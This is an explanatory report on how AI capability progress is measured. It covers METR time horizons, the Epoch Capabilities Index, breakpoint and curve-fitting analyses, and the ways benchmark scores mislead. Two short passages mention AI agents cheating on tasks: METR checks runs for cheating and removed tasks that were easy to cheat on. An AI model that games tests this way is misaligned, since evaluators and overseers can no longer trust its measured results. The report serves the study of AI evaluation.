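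Agents have done better on a separate track that counts training steps instead of time. In May 2026, agents run by the AI company Prime Intellect reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990, after about 10,000 experiments. They were good at combining known methods and tuning settings, but struggled to produce new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists a later series of 153 runs by 18 models. The best run, by Fable 5, took 2,726 steps, 9% below the May human record, compared with 2% in the first experiment. The spring 2026 results therefore already understate what newer models can do.

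### Has discovery sped up?

METR's August study looks for acceleration across many fields instead of a jump in one. It takes January 2026 as a possible breakpoint, the date at which a trend changes slope, and compares the pace of public discoveries before and after. The comparison includes discoveries whether or not they credit AI, so it can pick up effects that nobody has attributed to AI. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

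| Field | Series | Earlier pace | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, encryption software | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security | Vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| Mathematics | New papers in combinatorics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Mathematics | Solutions from Ben Green's list of 100 problems | 13 in 2019–2025 | 3 by August, one of them partial |
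| Algorithms | Strength of Stockfish | About 50 Elo points a year | No clear change |

The acceleration is clearest in security, although danger may not rise as fast as the number of reports. The security company VulnCheck found that disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to exploit rose by 10%. Exploitation can lag disclosure by months or years, so the gap may narrow. In cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, reports rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 by late June 2026, and the share with low severity fell from 78% to 61%, so the extra discoveries are not all trivial.

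In mathematics, METR judges that discovery has probably sped up, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Counting papers is a poor way to measure their content. Solutions to problems on lists of open problems measure something more valuable, but there are few of them. At the earlier rate, about 1.2 solutions to problems on Green's list would be expected in the first eight months after its December 2025 revision, and three or more would occur by chance about one time in eight. METR also counts a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude.

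The case has become stronger since August. In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). When METR made its count, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, the Poincaré conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the other six and is also on David Hilbert's and Stephen Smale's lists of problems. This single proof therefore changes three of METR's series, which should not count as three separate signs of acceleration.

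METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the field closest to AI R&D. It examined seven series, including the NanoGPT speedrun and Stockfish. Several of these series could hardly have shown a change by August. The leaderboard of the Hutter Prize, for compressing text, had not changed since October 2023. Gurobi, which sells software for solving optimisation problems, reports its speed once a year and had no figure for 2026 yet. The best proven bound on the cost of multiplying very large matrices last improved in 2024. Stockfish is more informative because testers measure every version on the same machine, and its pace of improvement did not change. NanoGPT improved steadily from September 2025 after months of little progress. METR can't tell whether unreported use of AI contributed to this.

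Differences in spending may explain part of the contrast between fields. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and no comparable sum has gone into chess programs. AI may also be better suited to finding bugs than to improving code that experts have optimised for years. Of METR's explanations, secrecy is the most important for the study of takeoff. Security researchers normally publish a vulnerability once someone has fixed it, but an AI company that finds a faster way to train models has good reason to keep it secret.

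Companies have disclosed a few such gains. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up one component of Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. OpenAI reported that work done partly by GPT-5.6 Sol had made its models more than 15% more efficient at generating text. None of the seven series would show either improvement. Anthropic has also limited how much the public version of Fable 5 helps with building frontier models, so contestants outside the company may have weaker tools for this kind of work than its own researchers have.

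## Combining many benchmarks into one long record

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two. A test can't show which model is better if every model fails it or scores close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that GPT-2 was far more capable than the first GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Similarly, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. It takes years of data to tell whether a trend has changed slope, so researchers have to join short records into a long one.

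Ho and colleagues combine existing benchmark scores into one long record, and Epoch AI uses their method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of model capability. The other long record is METR's time horizon.

### From scores to capability

Ho and colleagues assume that one number describes a model's capability and that two numbers describe a benchmark, its difficulty and its slope. The expected score is

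score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is an S-shaped curve. The score stays near zero while capability is far below difficulty, rises at a nearly constant rate in the middle, and flattens out near 100%. The table shows expected scores on a benchmark with a slope of 1.

| Capability minus difficulty | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 12% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

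Raising the gap from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the score, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds about one. Scores on a nearly saturated benchmark are therefore a poor measure of how much better a new model is. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a gap of 1 already gives a score of 88%, so the informative middle of the curve covers half the range of gaps that it does with a slope of 1.

The formula can compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as a third model has taken both of their tests. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark. A newer model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. The newest model has taken only the hard benchmark and scores 73%.

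If the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, the old model's capability is 0 and the newer model's is 2. A score of 27% means the newer model is one unit below the hard benchmark, which must have a difficulty of 3. The newest model is one unit above that, at 4. It is four units more capable than the old model, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark. The formula also predicts that the newest model would score 98% on the easy benchmark and the old one would score 5% on the hard one.

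The slopes are unknown too, and no set of numbers reproduces every score exactly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. Their program looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared errors plus a mild penalty on large values. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models connect the benchmarks poorly. They had about five scores for every unknown.

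Estimated capability rises steadily over time, even though the fit uses no release dates or data on computing power. Among models that set a new record, capability grew by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues combined this trend with data on training compute to estimate software progress, which outsiders can seldom measure. They estimated that each year developers needed about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability.

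On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula explains about 81% of the variation in scores, which is good for a model that gives each AI system a single number. Some of the remaining variation comes from specialisation. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has an overall ECI of 166, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts it at 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering.

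### Why the unit and the zero are arbitrary

Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change the scores either. The data therefore can't determine where zero falls on the scale or how large a unit is, so researchers have to choose both.

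Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch AI instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale fixes the freezing and boiling points of water. Those two models were 0.84 units apart in the original paper, so one unit in that paper equals roughly 24 ECI points.

The ECI scale is arbitrary, so a score means nothing by itself, and a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. But the ratio of two rates of increase doesn't depend on the choice of unit. If the record rises by 8 points a year and later by 16, its pace has doubled, and this would still be true if Epoch had set GPT-5's score at 500. The index can therefore be used to look for an acceleration, provided that equal steps on the scale are roughly equal steps in ability, an assumption some researchers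 dispute.

Every new result changes the fit a little, so an old model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. The estimated difficulty of new benchmarks is especially uncertain. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the data come from the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method then tends to overestimate difficulty.

### How METR measures time horizons

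METR measures task difficulty in human working time, which gives its scale a natural unit. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled contractors, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs four hours and another needs nine, the task counts as six hours long. Where it has no reliable timings, as with some tasks, it uses expert estimates. The contractors start with no background on the specific task, so an employee who already knew the code would often be faster.

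METR then runs each AI model six times on every task and checks the runs for cheating. It fits an S-shaped curve much like the one behind the ECI, but with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty, so each doubling of a task's length counts as an equal step. A model with a time horizon of two hours and a slope of 1 per doubling should succeed at 50% of two-hour tasks, 73% of one-hour tasks and 27% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be about 46 minutes.

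The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, though it is often mistaken for the length of time an AI agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

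METR's first paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated the trend. METR (2026) still found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but the forum essay *METR Time Horizons* notes that the new estimates were about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those from 2025 alone. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to three and a half raises the horizon's yearly growth from a factor of 3.3 to about 11.

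### Why long time horizons are uncertain

The enlarged set had about 230 tasks, and METR already called it nearly saturated in February 2026. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The best models could do nearly all of the shorter tasks, so their 50% point depended on the few long ones.

By Claude Opus 4.6, time horizon estimates had become very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. Cotra, who now works at METR, also notes that human completion times for long tasks are more often guesses.

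Doubling times are much more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task really took people twice as long, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. The result would be less secure if METR had given the hardest tasks to its fastest contractors, since the error would then grow with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data.

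### The 2024 breakpoint

To find out whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI extended the ECI back to December 2021 and kept only the 17 models that had set a record. It fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a breakpoint, and tried 5,000 possible dates for it. The best fit put the breakpoint at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, an increase of about 85%.

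Both the size and the date of the change are uncertain. Epoch recalculated them on many random resamples of the data. The 90% interval for the increase in pace runs from a factor of 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the breakpoint runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

Two lines can always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared them using the AIC and the BIC, two standard criteria that penalise additional parameters. Both favoured two lines, by factors of about 13.5 and 5.7. In 2,000 resamples, two lines scored better 90% of the time on the AIC and about 80% on the BIC. This is fairly good evidence from only 17 data points. But Epoch did not compare the two lines with a smooth curve, so the analysis supports a rise in the pace more strongly than a sudden change in April 2024.

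METR's time horizon series also sped up, by 40% from October 2024, according to Epoch's analysis. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 8.3 points a year corresponds to a doubling every seven months and 15.5 points a year to a doubling every four months, both close to METR's figures. The two records cover many of the same models and rely heavily on programming, so they are not fully independent evidence.

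The true speedup in time horizons may have been larger than METR's scale shows. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that, for AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Models could therefore move through this range with unusually little improvement. The record went from about 5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 30 minutes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, so the scale probably exaggerated progress before the breakpoint.

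Ho and colleagues hoped that an index of this kind could serve as an early warning. In simulated data with a single clean breakpoint, they could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But in real data on the 2024 acceleration, Epoch could date the breakpoint only to within a 17-month range, even with more than a year of later results.

### Eight curves, tested on later data

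Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is a more thorough test. It covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, *t* is the number of years since the first observation.

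| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Constant for each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a breakpoint | Constant, or constant on each side of the breakpoint |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but by less and less |
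| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, faster for larger p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite on a particular date |

The history of ship sizes showed how easily a researcher can find a formula that fits the past. Epoch guarded against this by testing each curve on data left out of the fit. For the ECI, it began with models released up to June 2024, fitted all eight curves and compared their forecasts with later observations. It then added one more observation to the fit and repeated the process until the data ran out. Its main measure was the average error over the following six months. Epoch also removed observations to see whether the ranking changed, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in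 at least 5% of these trials.

How often companies release models can distort such a test. Ten small releases in one spring would count for more than a single large release, even if the total gain was the same. Epoch therefore prepared the data in four ways:

- It used only models that set a record on release.
- It used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
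- It gave every day a data point, equal to the best score so far.
- It gave every day a data point but drew a straight line from each record to the next, so that the score rose gradually between releases.

The main conclusions were the same in all four versions. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the first were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. According to Epoch's fits, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

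The split had an advantage over the other curves because Epoch chose it after reasoning models had already done well. For any single measure, several curves in which the pace keeps rising also predicted well. The data therefore show that progress sped up, but not whether the new pace is constant or still increasing.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not trained models for these conditions. But the series includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily have gone undetected.

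Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, with some caution about what the term covers. Over the same few months, developers also began to spend more compute on each answer and to use more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, the subjects where Epoch found the acceleration. Progress in other subjects may have sped up less.

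AI's help with research is a less likely cause of the acceleration, which began in 2024. METR's trial found that AI tools were still slowing experienced programmers down in early 2025.

### Both records in late 2026

Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the ECI record had risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for other models. The trend for reasoning models began 4.7 points above the older trend, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. To reach AI Impacts' threshold of ten years, the jump would have had to be more than 60 points, but GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 are only 36 points apart.

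The jump also helps explain why Epoch's earlier breakpoint fell in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. A fit whose two lines must meet cannot represent a jump, so it has to place the breakpoint earlier. The new trend, extended backwards, crosses the old one in February 2024.

Progress has been steady since the jump. Thirteen reasoning models set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and the table compares six of them with the fitted line.

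| Model | Release | ECI | Trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

All thirteen lie within 2.2 points of the line, or about two months of progress. The public record up to June therefore shows no sign of a second acceleration. A small one could still be hidden, because the scores are uncertain. The 90% interval for Fable 5 spans 159.3 to 165.8, or more than five months of progress at the current rate.

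The later results are also close to the trend line. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 23 October that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra sharing first place. The trend line was at about 167 for that date. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by November. These models are all public, but Anthropic also keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, which includes unreleased models.

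METR updated its time horizons on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new set includes much longer tasks so that METR could measure the latest models. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the main results: GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

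These results test several earlier forecasts. In January, Cotra's median guess for the end of 2026 was a horizon of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40, so a 40-hour week is at the upper end of her range. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that the pace would start falling back towards one doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027, as developers ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning. This slowdown had not begun by November.

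Ho and colleagues came closest. They published a formula for converting their capability scale into time horizons. Extending their 2025 trend to October 2026 gives a time horizon of about 33 hours. Their forecast assumed that capability would keep growing at the same pace.

METR also added more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse on them. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The steady trend in time horizons applies to tasks with a clear test of success.

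## How benchmark scores can mislead

Suppose the record on a benchmark goes from 80% to 90%, then to 95% and 97.5%, with a year between results. Progress is slowing in percentage points, because each gain is half the size of the last, but it is steady when measured by the error rate, which halves every year. In July, METR (2026) surveyed ways of measuring AI agents and described a unit that suits measuring progress by error rate, the number of nines, which is −log₁₀(error rate). A success rate of 90% is one nine, and 99% is two.

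| Year | Score | Gain in points | Error rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | | 20% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 90% | 10 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 95% | 5 | 5% | 1.30 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 2.5 | 2.5% | 1.60 |

The better unit depends on how the AI system is used. METR notes that the last five points, from 95% to 100%, can be worth much more than five points in the middle of the scale, for example in an autopilot. But a scientist who can easily check an AI system's ideas might gain most from going from 0% to 5%.

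### Whether capability has a natural unit

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has a good vertical axis. To say that progress has sped up, we need a scale on which an extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as an extra degree does on a thermometer. Test scores rarely work like this. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but it would be absurd to say 50% better. On this view, benchmark data can rank models but can't show how far apart they are.

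Benchmark scores can mislead partly because they depend on which tasks someone chose. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, which has 300 problems. If a new model solves 60 more problems than the last one, the score rises by 20 points. The model may be much better at mathematics, or it may have learned a single skill that 60 similar problems require. Readers can't tell which without looking at the problems. Even the ranking of models can be unclear. In December 2025, one Gemini 3 model solved about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of an extra-hard set, while another solved 60% and 5%.

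According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which AI systems must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, while its predecessor, Opus 4.8, scored 1.5%. Much of this jump was probably specific to this kind of task, since the ECI record stayed close to its trend through October.

Combining benchmarks doesn't remove the problem. The ECI's S-shaped curves can differ in position and steepness but must otherwise have the same shape, so on every benchmark, going from 27% to 50% counts as much as going from 50% to 73%. The data can't confirm that this shape is right. When Ho and colleagues replaced the smooth curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, it explained almost exactly the same share of the variation in scores. Lewis thinks that changing the shape for all benchmarks together would make little difference to the overall trend.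 But if each benchmark could have its own shape, the ECI would give only a ranking of models.

### A possible artefact in both long records

The ECI and METR's time horizons both sped up in 2024, but they may not independently confirm each other, since Lewis suggests that both may contain the same measurement artefact. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, just as developers introduced models suited to such work. These benchmarks also separate models more sharply. In the ECI's fit, the slopes of benchmarks released since the start of 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones.

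METR's tasks also change in kind as they get harder. The easiest quarter are mostly single software actions, while most of the others require many actions in sequence. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, raising its success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises its success rate on the task from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement on single steps could therefore look like acceleration once the record depends on longer tasks.

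The mixture of tasks produces at least one strange result. If we edit METR's data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed, its estimated time horizon falls by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The ECI estimates a slope for each benchmark so that a sharper test does not register as faster progress, and this correction may have worked. Older benchmarks might also appear less sharp because most models in the data score near those benchmarks' maximum scores. Lewis did not refit the index to older and newer benchmarks separately, which would be an obvious test. Fithian's analysis of METR's tasks points in the opposite direction, implying that the scale made progress before 2024 look too fast. The artefact could account for part of the acceleration, but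 nobody has shown that it accounts for all of it.

The agreement between the two records is still weaker evidence than it seems. Lizka makes the same point about benchmarks in general, guessing that twenty benchmarks with the same trend might provide only as much evidence as about three independent ones.

### Predictions, time and money

Epoch AI defends the ECI as a linear scale, on which a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Epoch AI also converts ECI values back into expected scores on each benchmark, so anyone can test the scale by comparing those scores with real results. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from AI agents, offers another check. It fitted a simpler formula to its own data and ranked 74 models much as the ECI does, with a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

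These tests support the ranking more than the distances between scores. If someone stretched the upper half of the ECI scale and adjusted every benchmark's curve to match, the predicted benchmark scores would be the same. A better defence of the scale is that it helps people forecast things outside it. Ho and colleagues' 2025 trend, for instance, came fairly close to the time horizon METR reported in November 2026. A forecaster can use a scale that works this well without knowing whether its units match a true quantity of capability.

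Measures in time or money also have meaning outside a benchmark. Lizka trusts METR's time horizons more than most scores for this reason, and Lewis considers economic value perhaps the least bad measure. METR's survey includes the cost of reaching a fixed result. If a person needs $1,000 to reach it and an agent needs $50, the agent costs one-twentieth as much. Unlike several other comparisons with people, this ratio would still be useful if agents beat people at every budget.

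Even a benchmark with a meaningful unit does not settle whether progress is accelerating. The time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that increase exceeded all earlier progress in AI, which Lewis finds implausible as a statement about capability. The same increase is 1.3 doublings.

The choice of scale matters more for accelerations than for jumps. A record of 1, 4, 9 and 16 accelerates, but its square roots, 1, 2, 3 and 4, rise steadily. A record of 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 has a jump in the middle, and so do its square roots: 1.0, 1.4, 1.7, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.5. A smooth change of scale can remove an acceleration, but creating or hiding a sudden jump would require distorting the scale at one particular point, as 60 similar problems on a benchmark would do.

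### Memorised answers and faulty tests

Models can score well on a benchmark because the answers were in their training data. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and a program runs tests on each attempted fix. The projects are public, so the original fixes easily end up in training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce specific details of problems or fixes. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one problem, the tests required a new setting that the instructions did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from a later version of the software.

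Faulty tests can also make scores too low. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests, for example, required a specific function name that the instructions never gave. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems in the whole benchmark were flawed. OpenAI found about 82 flawed problems, which is 16% of the benchmark even if all the problems it did not audit were sound.

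If no model could solve those 82 problems without having seen the answers, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but this apparent slowdown may have occurred mainly because few solvable problems were left.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If all the broken tasks were impossible, a model could not have scored 80.3% without memorised answers. Some can be passed with an incomplete fix because their tests check too little. Engineers judged this the most common problem, affecting 9.4% of the benchmark, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%. Because some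 faults raise scores and others lower them, the 57-point rise is a poor guide to how much the models improved.

The best reply to doubts about memorisation is that models have also improved on new problems. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, accept that memorisation has inflated some scores, but cite the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems are new each year. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points in 2024, after experts translated the problems into formal language. In 2025 its Gemini Deep Think scored 35 without such help. METR's survey cites an even clearer case. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and no training data contained a disproof. Such results show that the progress is real, but they are too infrequent to measure its pace.

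Developers can also tune a model to a type of test without showing it any answers. Epoch AI acknowledges that this can make the ECI too high for some models, and that developers may publish only their best scores. To limit selective reporting, it runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards. Tuning matters most to a history of record scores if it has increased over time. The trend is still correct if every model's score is 5 points too high, but if the excess grows from 1 point to 5, some of the apparent progress isn't real.

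### Code that passes tests but falls short in use

A benchmark can overstate how useful a model is even when the model has not memorised the answers. In March, METR (2026) compared the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of the software's maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore scaled the results so that an approval rate of 68% counted as 100%.

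Even with this allowance, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when automatic tests did. Some rejected changes were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke existing code or failed to fix the problem.

A constant gap between test scores and maintainers' approval would make the models look better than they were without distorting the trend. METR found that approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). When it included only models that were the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). This is weak evidence that the tests exaggerated the pace of progress.

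METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the faults. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rejection rate may be quite different for models from late 2026. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. It found one exception when it checked 27 problems, but OpenAI's audit suggests there would be more among the hardest problems.

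### Spending and release dates

A score also depends on how much computing power the model is allowed to use. METR's survey cites AlphaCode, an older programming system, which solved almost no problems on the first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts per problem, and over 30% with a million. A record could therefore jump without any new model. The philosopher Toby Ord warns that if the cost of the best AI runs grows faster than time horizons do, the trend will increasingly show what is possible rather than what is practical.

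Spending limits can hide progress too. The UK's AI Security Institute capped one evaluation at 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, models succeeded so often that it could not calculate their time horizons. Evaluators can reduce both problems by publishing scores at several levels of spending. METR argues that new models achieve some results that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price, so higher spending probably does not explain all the gains.

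Release dates are a smaller source of error. If a company holds a model back for six months while capability rises at 14 ECI points a year, the record may show no progress for six months and then a jump of seven points. AI Impacts' formula allows for such delays, but a simple comparison of slopes over two short periods does not. METR may also measure a model some time after its release, or skip it, which can leave the latest part of the record incomplete. The record also omits models that companies never release.

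### Changed tests and the August 2026 audit

When an organisation revises its benchmark, old and new results may no longer be comparable. In January 2026 METR added tasks, removed some that were confusing or easy to cheat on, and moved to different evaluation software. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. METR (2026) later reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered time horizons by up to 20% for recent models and by less for earlier ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If time horizons double every four months, that is roughly six weeks of progress. Corrections that affect new models more than old ones also change the estimated pace of progress.

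Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tested how closely METR's two versions matched. For seven models with results on both, each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). Progress at one doubling every seven months on the old version would therefore look like one every 5.8 months on the new. Combining old results for early models with new results for later ones could show an acceleration that never happened. The essay *METR Time Horizons* treated the faster pace as the most important news in the January update, but some of the difference may have come from the revision.

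This comparison was part of an audit of public evidence up to 12 August 2026. Costa selected 62 AI systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The audit also covered 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, mostly releases and benchmark results. Costa had planned to forecast AI milestones, but found that the data could not support this without strong extra assumptions.

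One limitation was that few systems had data on both resources and capability. Costa wanted to relate training compute to METR's time horizons, but only seven systems had both figures.

| | Training compute known | Training compute unknown |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon available | 7 closed | 19 closed |
| No METR time horizon | 35 open-weight, 1 closed | None |

The gaps are not random, since compute was unknown for every closed system released in 2026 in the sample. A forecast based on the seven complete cases would therefore depend on older models from companies that were more open at the time. However, the shortage is partly specific to METR's measure. Ho and colleagues combined compute data with their own capability scale, which draws on many more benchmarks.

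Links between benchmarks were also uncertain. Six of the systems had scores on both MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A gain of 1 percentage point on MMLU corresponded to a gain of 1.31 points on MMLU-Pro. The equivalent ratio was 0.98 on the log-odds scale and 1.98 on the logarithm of the score. Depending on the unit, then, switching to the new test could double apparent progress or leave it unchanged. With so few systems, Costa could reliably detect only differences of about 25% or more between two versions of a test. Detecting a 10% difference would require roughly 23 to 31 systems with results on both.

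The evidence also came from few independent sources. METR's time horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results, or 73%. By a standard index of concentration, the effective number of sources was 1.85, which is slightly more concentrated than if two sources had each supplied half the results. If METR's tasks have a bias, all 52 results may share it. But Costa chose many of the systems for an analysis built around METR's data and describes the sample as selective, so the 73% figure does not apply to AI evaluation as a whole.

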